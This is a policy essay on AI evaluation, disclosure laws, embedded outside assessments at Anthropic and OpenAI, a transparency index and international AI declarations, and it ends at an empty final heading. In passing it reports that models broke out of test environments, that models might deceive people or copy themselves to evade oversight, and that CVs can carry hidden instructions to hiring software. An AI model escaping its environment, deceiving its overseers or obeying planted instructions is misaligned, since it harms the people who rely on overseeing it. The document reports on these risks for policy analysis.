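In this hypothetical example, an American company releases a chatbot that employers also use to rank job applicants. The figures below are invented, as is the company's promised uplift threshold.

| Test | Result | Standard | Outcome | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Selects 40% of men and 28% of women | Four-fifths rule of thumb | Falls short | Employer publishes the ratio and may keep using the model |
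| Uplift study | Novices' success rises from 20% to 35% | Extra safeguards if the rate doubles | Passes | Company releases it with ordinary safeguards |
| Competitive assessment | Six months ahead of the best Chinese model | None; the comparison is the result | Does well | Officials can recommend it to allies |
| NSA benchmark | Completes most of the hacking tasks | Classified | Covered | Company may give the government early access |
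| Political neutrality | Equally helpful to both parties in 95% of pairs | No official pass mark | Probably acceptable | Federal agencies may buy it |

The company could truthfully announce that its model had done well in "independent evaluations" and leave out the first row, and a civil rights group could truthfully announce that the model had done badly in one. If the uplift threshold referred to the odds of success instead of the rate, the model would fail that test too, even though the volunteers had done the same things. Nobody in this example has to stop selling or using the model because of these results.

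Improving one result can also worsen another. The company might train the model to refuse more chemistry questions, which would reduce uplift but could lower its score in a comparison with Chinese models. More training in programming would improve its position in that comparison but also make it better at hacking. A buyer therefore can't combine the five results into a single grade without deciding how much each matters, and the camps disagree about that.

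The people who run the tests have more in common than the people who ask for them. They all need to draw a fair sample, write clear questions, record which version of the model they tested and work out whether a difference is due to chance. Many now use one model to grade another's answers, and have to check that the grader is reliable. NIST's list of open questions about measurement includes when to trust such graders, how to report uncertainty and what to use as a human baseline. The answers would help both a bias auditor with 100 applicants of each sex and a virologist with 20 volunteers in each group. The rights camp could also use the hidden-instruction attacks in the DeepSeek report, because an applicant might hide instructions to a hiring program in a CV.

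The data overlap much less. Evaluators can put a set of written questions to any model they have access to, so a laboratory that already runs cyber benchmarks could add Anthropic's political pairs within days. A bias audit of hiring software needs employers' records of real applicants, including their sex and race. An uplift study in biology needs volunteers, a laboratory and someone who knows which details are too dangerous to publish. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, published as a draft in August 2026, starts from the observation that requirements and methods vary with the use of a system and that evaluators tailor many parts of a test to one application. A government could still save money by giving all its evaluators the same statisticians and secure computers, but it would have to pay separately for the applicants' records and the virology laboratory.

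## What "transparency" discloses, and to whom

Access to evaluation results varies. Employers in New York City have to publish their bias audits, while the NSA keeps its benchmark secret and the US institute has stopped releasing reports on particular models. People who call for "transparency" may want to change any of these practices, or may be asking for something other than test results.

In AI policy, transparency means disclosure, and its content depends mostly on who has to disclose what to whom. One company could publish the name of every website in its training data without telling a job applicant why its software rejected her. Another could let outside researchers work in its offices and read its internal records but publish almost nothing. Both could truthfully call themselves transparent. These were the main arrangements in early December 2026:

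| Recipient | What they get | Rule or agreement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused a job or loan | Notice and reasons | EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | Main duties postponed to December 2027 |
| Author or other rights holder | Summary of training data | EU AI Act, Article 53 | In force for new models; older ones have until August 2027 |
| State government | Incident reports and summaries of risk | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | California's in force; New York's due in January 2027 |
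| Federal buyer | Documentation, sometimes system prompts | Procurement guidance of December 2025 | In force |
| Chosen assessor | Internal models and records | Private agreements | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The public | Risk frameworks and reports on new models | SB 53 | In force |

### Applicants, authors, officials and buyers

Under the EU AI Act, an employer or lender that uses a high-risk system has to tell people that AI is making, or helping to make, a decision about them. Someone whom the decision seriously affects, such as a rejected applicant, can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right doesn't cover AI that runs critical infrastructure, and other laws can restrict it.

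The EU has postponed the first of these duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation gave companies 16 more months, until 2 December 2027, to comply with the rules for standalone high-risk systems, which include hiring and credit software. The right to an explanation covers the same systems, so it will probably be of little use before then. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks the Act demands too much of companies and the EU has only delayed those demands, but the delay does matter to people whom an employer's software rejects in the meantime.

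Europeans can still use the General Data Protection Regulation, an older law that covers decisions made entirely by machine. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a ten-euro-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that she was entitled to know how the scoring firm had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula would not count as an explanation. If the firm thought the answer would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

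The AI Act's best-known transparency duties, in Article 50, require disclosing that AI was used but not giving reasons for its decisions. Companies must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on generated images, sound and text, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must say that it is one. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, although the EU gave generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. By contrast, job applicants in Europe may have to wait until the end of 2027 to find out that a machine ranked their applications.

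Article 53 of the EU AI Act is meant to help people like a novelist who suspects that a company trained its model on her books. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data. The European Commission's template asks for the names of large public datasets and the internet domains that supplied the most text, but not for individual works. Companies can also withhold the details of data they licensed from private owners. The novelist might learn that a pirate library was one of the main sources, but not whether the company's copy included her novel. Developers of free open-weight models must publish the summary too, though the Act exempts them from some other paperwork.

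California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes any part outside evaluators played.

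Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The public can't get these incident reports through a records request and will have only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. In the documents they publish, developers may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe the kind of information they removed and why.

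SB 53 mostly requires what the catastrophic-risk camp means by transparency. A developer can comply fully without disclosing that its model gives women worse career advice. The law's computing threshold also excludes almost all hiring software, and it could exclude a company that learns to train a powerful model with less computing.

New York's RAISE Act now mainly requires disclosure. The legislature's original bill would have prohibited the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law exempts universities doing academic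 research and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Federal buyers get different documents. The "woke AI" order lets a vendor show that it has been open about any ideological judgments in its model by disclosing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before the user types anything. The vendor can disclose its specifications or test results instead, and the order directs agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. A system prompt could help an agency notice, for example, that a vendor has told its chatbot to avoid a subject. But the agency doesn't have to publish the prompt, and the taxpayers who use the chatbot may never see it.

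### A federal order about state disclosure laws

Many US disclosure laws are state laws, and in December 2025 President Trump set out to override some of them. California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, 2025) objects to some state disclosure requirements but also raises the possibility of a federal one. Section 4 told the commerce secretary to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, including any that force developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment. Section 6 told the Federal Communications Commission to start considering, within 90 days of the list's publication, a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

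Someone who thinks companies should deal with one rulebook instead of 50 can consistently support both sections. But the order doesn't specify what the federal standard should require companies to disclose, to whom or how quickly. A standard that required only a short description of each model would still be a "disclosure standard", and it could displace California's incident reports.

The First Amendment objection is that a law requiring a company to publish something compels it to speak. American courts usually allow governments to require companies to disclose plain facts, such as a food's ingredients, but are stricter when a company has to express an opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and misinformation, because it thought the law probably went beyond facts. An incident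 report under SB 53 resembles a list of ingredients, but a developer's judgment about whether its model could cause a catastrophe is closer to an opinion, so a requirement to publish that judgment is probably easier to challenge.

The order produced less in its first year than it called for. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three main federal attempts to override state AI laws by late November: the order, a White House framework for legislation and a draft policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The list doesn't include an FCC disclosure standard. The FTC was supposed to issue its statement by 11 March but didn't publish a draft for comment until 1 July. The draft concerns state laws that might make models alter truthful answers, and in it the FTC argues that federal rules could override a law like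 Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

Colorado's law was the only target the order named. The 2024 version required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, so the lawsuits weren't the only pressure. EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". A rejected applicant in Colorado may still be told that software was involved, but the employer has fewer duties to check whether the software is fair.

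Congress may decide how far states can regulate transparency. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal largely with risk transparency and incident reporting. In November, Trahan called instead for a "floor" that would let more protective state laws survive.

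A federal floor is easy to apply only when two laws differ in one respect. If Congress gave companies ten days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would clearly be more protective and California's 15-day deadline less so. The comparison would be harder if the federal law also covered more kinds of incident than New York's but kept the reports secret, while New York published a summary. Someone would then have to decide whether speed, scope or publicity protects people most, and the camps would disagree.

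### What a chosen assessor may see and publish

All of these laws leave developers to describe their own models. In the autumn of 2026, two companies began giving outside assessors more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and conclusions.

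The main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Six of its staff now have desks and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR had much less freedom a few months earlier, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text (METR, 2026).

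In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the pilot programme that followed. On 16 November it named METR; Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

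The published terms differ a good deal:

| Assessment | Access | Limits on publication | What the assessor may reveal about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's research, autumn 2026 | Extensive internal data and a private risk report | Anthropic may redact any non-public information | Whether redactions affected the findings |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and refusals affected its conclusions |
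| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | OpenAI may ask to redact non-public information; no results on internal-only models | What access it asked for and what OpenAI refused |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends. These researchers will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish their findings about it. If that model deceived its operators, the unredacted findings would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public. This is a large exclusion because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

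Apollo's terms also restrict its use of what staff say in conversation, such as an engineer's remark that a monitoring system was off for a week. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and describes them as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo has already used them. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

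Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some lessons. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole, since OpenAI runs it voluntarily, but says it doesn't keep Altman's promise. That seems right. The team in an "embedded assessment" may be paid or unpaid, have access for a week or a year, and report to the public or to the company, so outsiders can tell little from the phrase alone about what they will learn.

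### How one disclosure can crowd out another

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much disclosure can vary with the recipient. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In a private version that METR read, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but said that exceeding two seemed "plausible". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both versions were defensible, but the public one would have left readers more confident than Anthropic was that the figure was below two.

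METR published two documents on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The broader *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the redacted evidence.

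A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report on 27 November. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that he could see why Anthropic wouldn't publish the material, but that this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

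Byrne has the stronger argument. The risk that a competitor will copy a method depends on who reads the report, and a parliamentary committee doesn't train models. A leak would do real harm, but Anthropic already accepts that risk with METR. If the company sends the report to the committee, though, the public will depend on two groups of confidential readers instead of one.

Redactions are easier to defend when the details would help someone do harm, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. A laboratory can publish the method's success rate without the method itself, but outside researchers then can't reproduce the test, so someone they trust has to check it privately. Some commercial secrets are also dangerous to publish, such as a training method that would help a careless competitor, but a company has a reason to overestimate how many of its secrets are dangerous.

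Confidential access could also make an assessor more cautious, because an assessor that needs the same companies' permission next year has a reason to contest only the most important redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions apart from what the report points out. That assurance is useful, but readers have to take METR's word for what mattered.

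Companies can also prefer one recipient to another. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). A month later it announced employee-like access for METR. One decision needn't have caused the other, and White wrote in her letter that Anthropic valued its work with the institute. But as long as both kinds of access are voluntary, a company can call itself open to scrutiny while choosing who scrutinises it.

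Legislatures similarly replace duties to act with duties to disclose. Colorado replaced much of its duty to test with a duty to give notice, and New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases but kept the reporting requirement. Disclosure is easier to agree on because it burdens companies less and every camp can hope to use the information.

### Whose transparency the index measures

Since 2023, researchers led by a group at Stanford University have tried to measure companies' openness with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index covers *foundation models*, general-purpose models that other products build on. Its 100 indicators cover how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the first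 edition was meant to help academics who use commercial models, policymakers, and consumers who want to understand a model's limits or seek redress.

The latest edition is from December 2025. Xiong, Liang and Bommasani (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies:

| Company | Score | First scored in 2025? |
|---|---:|---|
| IBM | 95 | No |
| Writer | 72 | No |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | No |
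| Anthropic | 46 | No |
| Google | 41 | No |
| Amazon | 39 | No |
| OpenAI | 35 | No |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Yes |
| Meta | 31 | No |
| Alibaba | 26 | Yes |
| Mistral | 18 | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | Yes |
| xAI | 14 | Yes |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives companies an average score of about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Xiong and colleagues describe this as a deterioration, and some companies did disclose much less, such as Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31. But part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The four newly added companies average 21.5, and without them the overall average is 49. The team also added indicators for areas such as data acquisition and the monitoring of models in use, and made several old ones harder to satisfy. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have lost points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency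 in AI is on the decline* mentions the change in criteria but still presents the lower scores as a decline in transparency.

Comparisons within 2025 are more reliable. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power and what happens once people use their models. The three highest scorers mainly sell to businesses, whose lawyers and technical staff ask for documentation before they sign. OpenAI and Google, whose models are far more widely used, scored less than half as much as IBM. Pressure from buyers may explain some of this gap, though three companies are too few to be sure.

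The index's indicators are most useful to rights holders, academic researchers and business customers. A novelist benefits if a company names its data sources, and a firm choosing a supplier benefits from a description of the model's limits. But a perfect score wouldn't entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation. The index counts only public disclosures, so a company can't earn a point by letting METR read its private records.

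Giving every indicator one point is also a choice about what matters. Suppose two companies each score 50, one for thoroughly disclosing its data and labour practices and the other for thoroughly disclosing its risk tests. Someone from the rights and fairness camp would probably call the first more transparent, while someone from the catastrophic-risk camp would probably choose the second. A company would also get the same credit for disclosing a bad test result as a good one, which is sensible in a measure of openness but makes the score a poor guide to which model is safer or fairer.

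### Whether seeing is enough

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society, argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people expect too much of transparency. Its defenders often assume that anyone who can see inside a system can understand it and hold somebody responsible for it. The paper lists ten reasons to doubt this. A company with nothing to fear from exposure can ignore it. An organisation can bury the important page among thousands of others. Disclosure can harm people, for example when a dataset reveals private facts about them. Engineers may not understand their own system even when they can read the code, and the system may have changed by the time anyone reads about it.

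They also objected that transparency often puts the work on individuals. A rejected applicant who receives a technical explanation has to understand it, find a lawyer and complain, while the employer continues as before. Ananny and Crawford wanted people to look *across* a system instead of only inside it, at the institutions that build it, the people who use it and the power each has. The bias audits in New York support their argument, because an employer can publish a terrible impact ratio and keep using the software.

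One reply is that people can often get useful reasons without seeing inside the system. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed *counterfactual explanations*, which tell someone the smallest change that would have produced a different result. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been £35,000 instead of £30,000. She can check the figure, correct a mistake or try again later, but she can't tell from the explanation whether the bank treats women worse than men.

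Another reply is that disclosure works when it reaches people as they make a decision. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued this in *Full Disclosure* (2007), and a favourite example is the hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants have had to display in their windows since 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-related illness had fallen by about a fifth after the grades were introduced. But in 2019 Daniel Ho and two colleagues reanalysed the data and found no clear effect. A salmonella outbreak had raised admissions before the grades began, which made the later fall look like an improvement. If a letter in a restaurant window may have had little effect, a hundred-page risk report seems unlikely to have much through its readers alone.

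Disclosure can do more when somebody has the power to act on it. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own published framework. Without publication, the attorney general would have nothing to compare with the company's conduct. Ananny and Crawford could accept this approach, since the law covers the company as well as its model. But the company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the law gives the state no power to reject the change.

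## What shared words gain and cost in declarations, accords and laws

California's legislators had to specify in SB 53 what a developer must publish and by when, because a court may have to enforce the law. Governments that sign a joint declaration can leave such details open, as they did at four AI summits between 2023 and 2026. Two texts from the autumn of 2026 are similarly loose: an accord that company leaders signed at the White House, and a "Manchester Compact" that the British prime minister wants the G20, a group of large economies, to adopt.

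| Text | Who signed | Harms named | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Bias, privacy, disinformation, misuse, loss of control | Shared evidence; national policies |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades oversight | A network of institutes; work on risk thresholds |
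| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Digital divides, market concentration, threats to reliable information | Projects on public-interest AI, energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Energy demand; unspecified "security aspects" | Voluntary platforms and guidance |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack | Internal controls, audits, board oversight |
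| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Nobody yet | Loss of control; misuse | Four "guardrails" |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) addresses concerns from every camp. It mentions fairness and bias for the rights camp, "catastrophic" harm for the catastrophic-risk camp, cybersecurity for the national-security camp, and a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation for the industry-growth camp. Its commitments are so weak that it is hard to see how any government could have broken them. The signatories, who included the United States and China, resolved to build a shared understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ. They encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency" about their plans for measuring harmful capabilities.

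At the same summit, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies recognised the importance of working together on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China had signed the declaration but was not in this group. Only ten countries backed this more definite idea, compared with the 28 that signed the declaration, but Britain had invited fewer governments to the testing session, so the difference doesn't show how many rejected the idea.

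The most specific summit text was the ministerial statement from Seoul, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In it, 27 countries and the EU described two kinds of severe risk. A model might substantially help a terrorist group acquire chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

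The ministers also wanted an international scientific report on advanced AI before the Paris summit, and it came out in January 2025. They had hoped to help set thresholds too, but companies set most of them. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and only notes the voluntary commitments from earlier summits. Sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to set their own thresholds, and many have since done so in their frontier safety frameworks.

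The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, shifted the focus to access to AI, its energy use and its effects on work. It does not mention weapons or loss of control. One of its priorities calls for AI to be safe, but also open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, secure and trustworthy. "Safe" or "safety" appears 15 times in the body of the Bletchley declaration, six times in the Paris statement and not at all in the New Delhi one.

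The American government refused to sign even this, though it never explained why and may have objected to something else. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit gave some clues. He said that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety", as The Journal reported. He also mocked the speech in which Kamala Harris had applied the word "safety" to the full range of AI's harms. But he did not reject everything that people had called safety. In the extract in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he promised to stop authoritarian regimes from using stolen AI to strengthen their armies and spy on people. He was taking up the national-security camp's concerns without using the catastrophic-risk camp's term for them. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the speech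 as a move away from treating AI as "inherently a safety issue".

Britain also refused to sign. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government had agreed with much of the declaration but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on the "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. When asked whether Britain was following the Americans, the prime minister's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. The Law Gazette thought the two governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". If so, people can misread a joint refusal as easily as a joint signature. Britain wanted more on security, while Vance's speech was largely a warning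 against regulation.

A year later both governments, along with China and Russia, endorsed the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade. In the section closest to the old subject, "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories say only that understanding "the potential security aspects" remains important. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and in most cases the signatories "take note" of a project without promising to join it. According to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), India widened the subject from frontier risks to economic development, which many poorer countries had good reason to want.

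Britain's complaint in 2025 that the Paris declaration was vague would apply at least as strongly to the New Delhi declaration. Either vagueness was only part of its objection to Paris or the government had since become more tolerant of it. More countries signed as the promises weakened, but the hosts also invited more each time, so the weaker wording may not be why more signed.

### A network without "safety" in its name

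In one case, a shared ambition led to a new organisation: the leaders in Seoul wanted a network of public bodies that test AI, and six months later ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members planned to research risks, develop common testing methods and shared ways to interpret the results, and help countries with less expertise, according to their mission statement, published by the Government of Canada as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

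In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex used a blunter headline, "renamed without 'safety'".

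All ten members stayed: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Their own institutes use different labels. Singapore's and Canada's still have "safety" in their names, while France's is called the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security.

The network's stated aims narrowed slightly. In 2024 its members wanted to understand risks "in order to minimize harm", whereas the British announcement of the new name is mostly about measuring what advanced AI can do. But common testing methods had been a priority from the start, and the network has since produced some. By its meeting in Seoul in July 2026, it had completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Under this guidance, evaluators should decide what a test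 is for before choosing a benchmark, make their settings and scoring comparable with those of other evaluators, try several ways of getting the model to do its best, and keep proper logs.

This work is useful and fairly dull, which is probably why ten governments could agree on it. Each evaluator still chooses what to test, so the members did not have to decide which harm matters most.

### The White House accord and the Manchester Compact

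On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor does the same, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. The risks to monitor include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other computer systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments.

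The accord specifies who does what inside a company but is vague about how dangerous a model has to be before somebody must act. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The companies are to make sure that problems get fixed, but they face no penalty if they don't. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the firms should police themselves.

Supporters of Trump's AI "constitution" disagreed within a day about how much it had achieved. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets Sacks as treating the job as finished. The document allows both views because it says laws might "eventually" make sense.

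Voluntary testing predates the accord. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that 15 companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023 and that Apple joined them in 2024. All of the Trump accord's six signatories except xAI were among the 15. The companies had promised Biden that they would let outsiders test their models and would prioritise research on discrimination and privacy. Trump's accord lists a narrower set of risks. By mid-November 2026 two of its signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, had announced arrangements for embedded outside assessors, but pressures other than the accord, including the summer's incidents, could explain that.

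The Manchester Compact is still a proposal. Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July, announced it to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and wants the G20 to agree on it during Britain's presidency in 2027. He was responding partly to a letter from the leaders of the AI Security Institute. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable models (Self, 2026, *Burnham*).

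*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four guardrails. People must be able to notice when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI is "a force for good" and out of the hands of "bad actors".

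Burnham has revived the label "AI safety", which Vance rejected, and put it at the top of his G20 agenda without renaming the Security Institute. He uses it mainly in the catastrophic-risk camp's sense. His guardrails don't mention discrimination. The first begins "AI does what we want", which is a sensible demand if the danger is a system that nobody controls, but is much less useful to a woman rejected by hiring software that did exactly what the employer wanted. Some G20 governments would also disagree about who the "bad actors" are.

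The institute is due to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, so the compact may soon have more content. Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait until the November 2027 leaders' summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### The case for loose wording

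Governments often have to act before they agree on why. In 2023 nobody could prove how dangerous frontier models would become, and people who had spent their careers working on discrimination were not going to be persuaded at one summit that extinction came first. If the hosts at Bletchley had insisted on ranking the harms, there might have been no declaration. The declaration gave officials a reason to meet again, and six months later ministers wrote a more specific statement.

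The network is the best example for this argument because its founders cited the Seoul statement as their starting point. That is reasonably strong evidence that the text mattered, though officials who already knew each other might have built a network anyway. Britain's own institute is a weaker example because, although it launched on the second day of the Bletchley summit, its predecessor had already been working for months.

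Precise wording can also go out of date. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted systems by their purpose and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year, legislators had to add rules for a technology that fitted none of the categories. A declaration in favour of "safe AI" would not have needed rewriting. But the final Act does cover general-purpose models, which shows that a detailed text can be corrected when it misses something important.

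Another gain from shared words is testing capacity, since one test can serve several camps, as the British and American test of Kimi K3 did. There is strong evidence that governments have built this capacity, but the evidence that every camp can use it is weak, because their testing institutes have published far more on cyberattacks and weapons than on discrimination.

Flexible labels may also help institutions outlast the governments that created them. Both institutes did, and the network, founded in the last weeks of the Biden administration, still had its American member in July 2026. The network's new name, which emphasizes measurement, plausibly made it easier for an administration whose vice president derided "AI safety" to stay. This is a guess, because the American institute had already remained a member for about six months under its own new name while the network kept its old one,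 and nobody has found a comparable network that kept "safety" in its name and lost the Americans.

The defence of vague wording is strongest for a first agreement when another meeting is already planned. A vague promise then does little harm, because its signatories will have to return to it with better evidence. The Seoul ministers did return to Bletchley's subjects and made them more precise, but their successors in Paris moved on to other subjects.

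### The case against it

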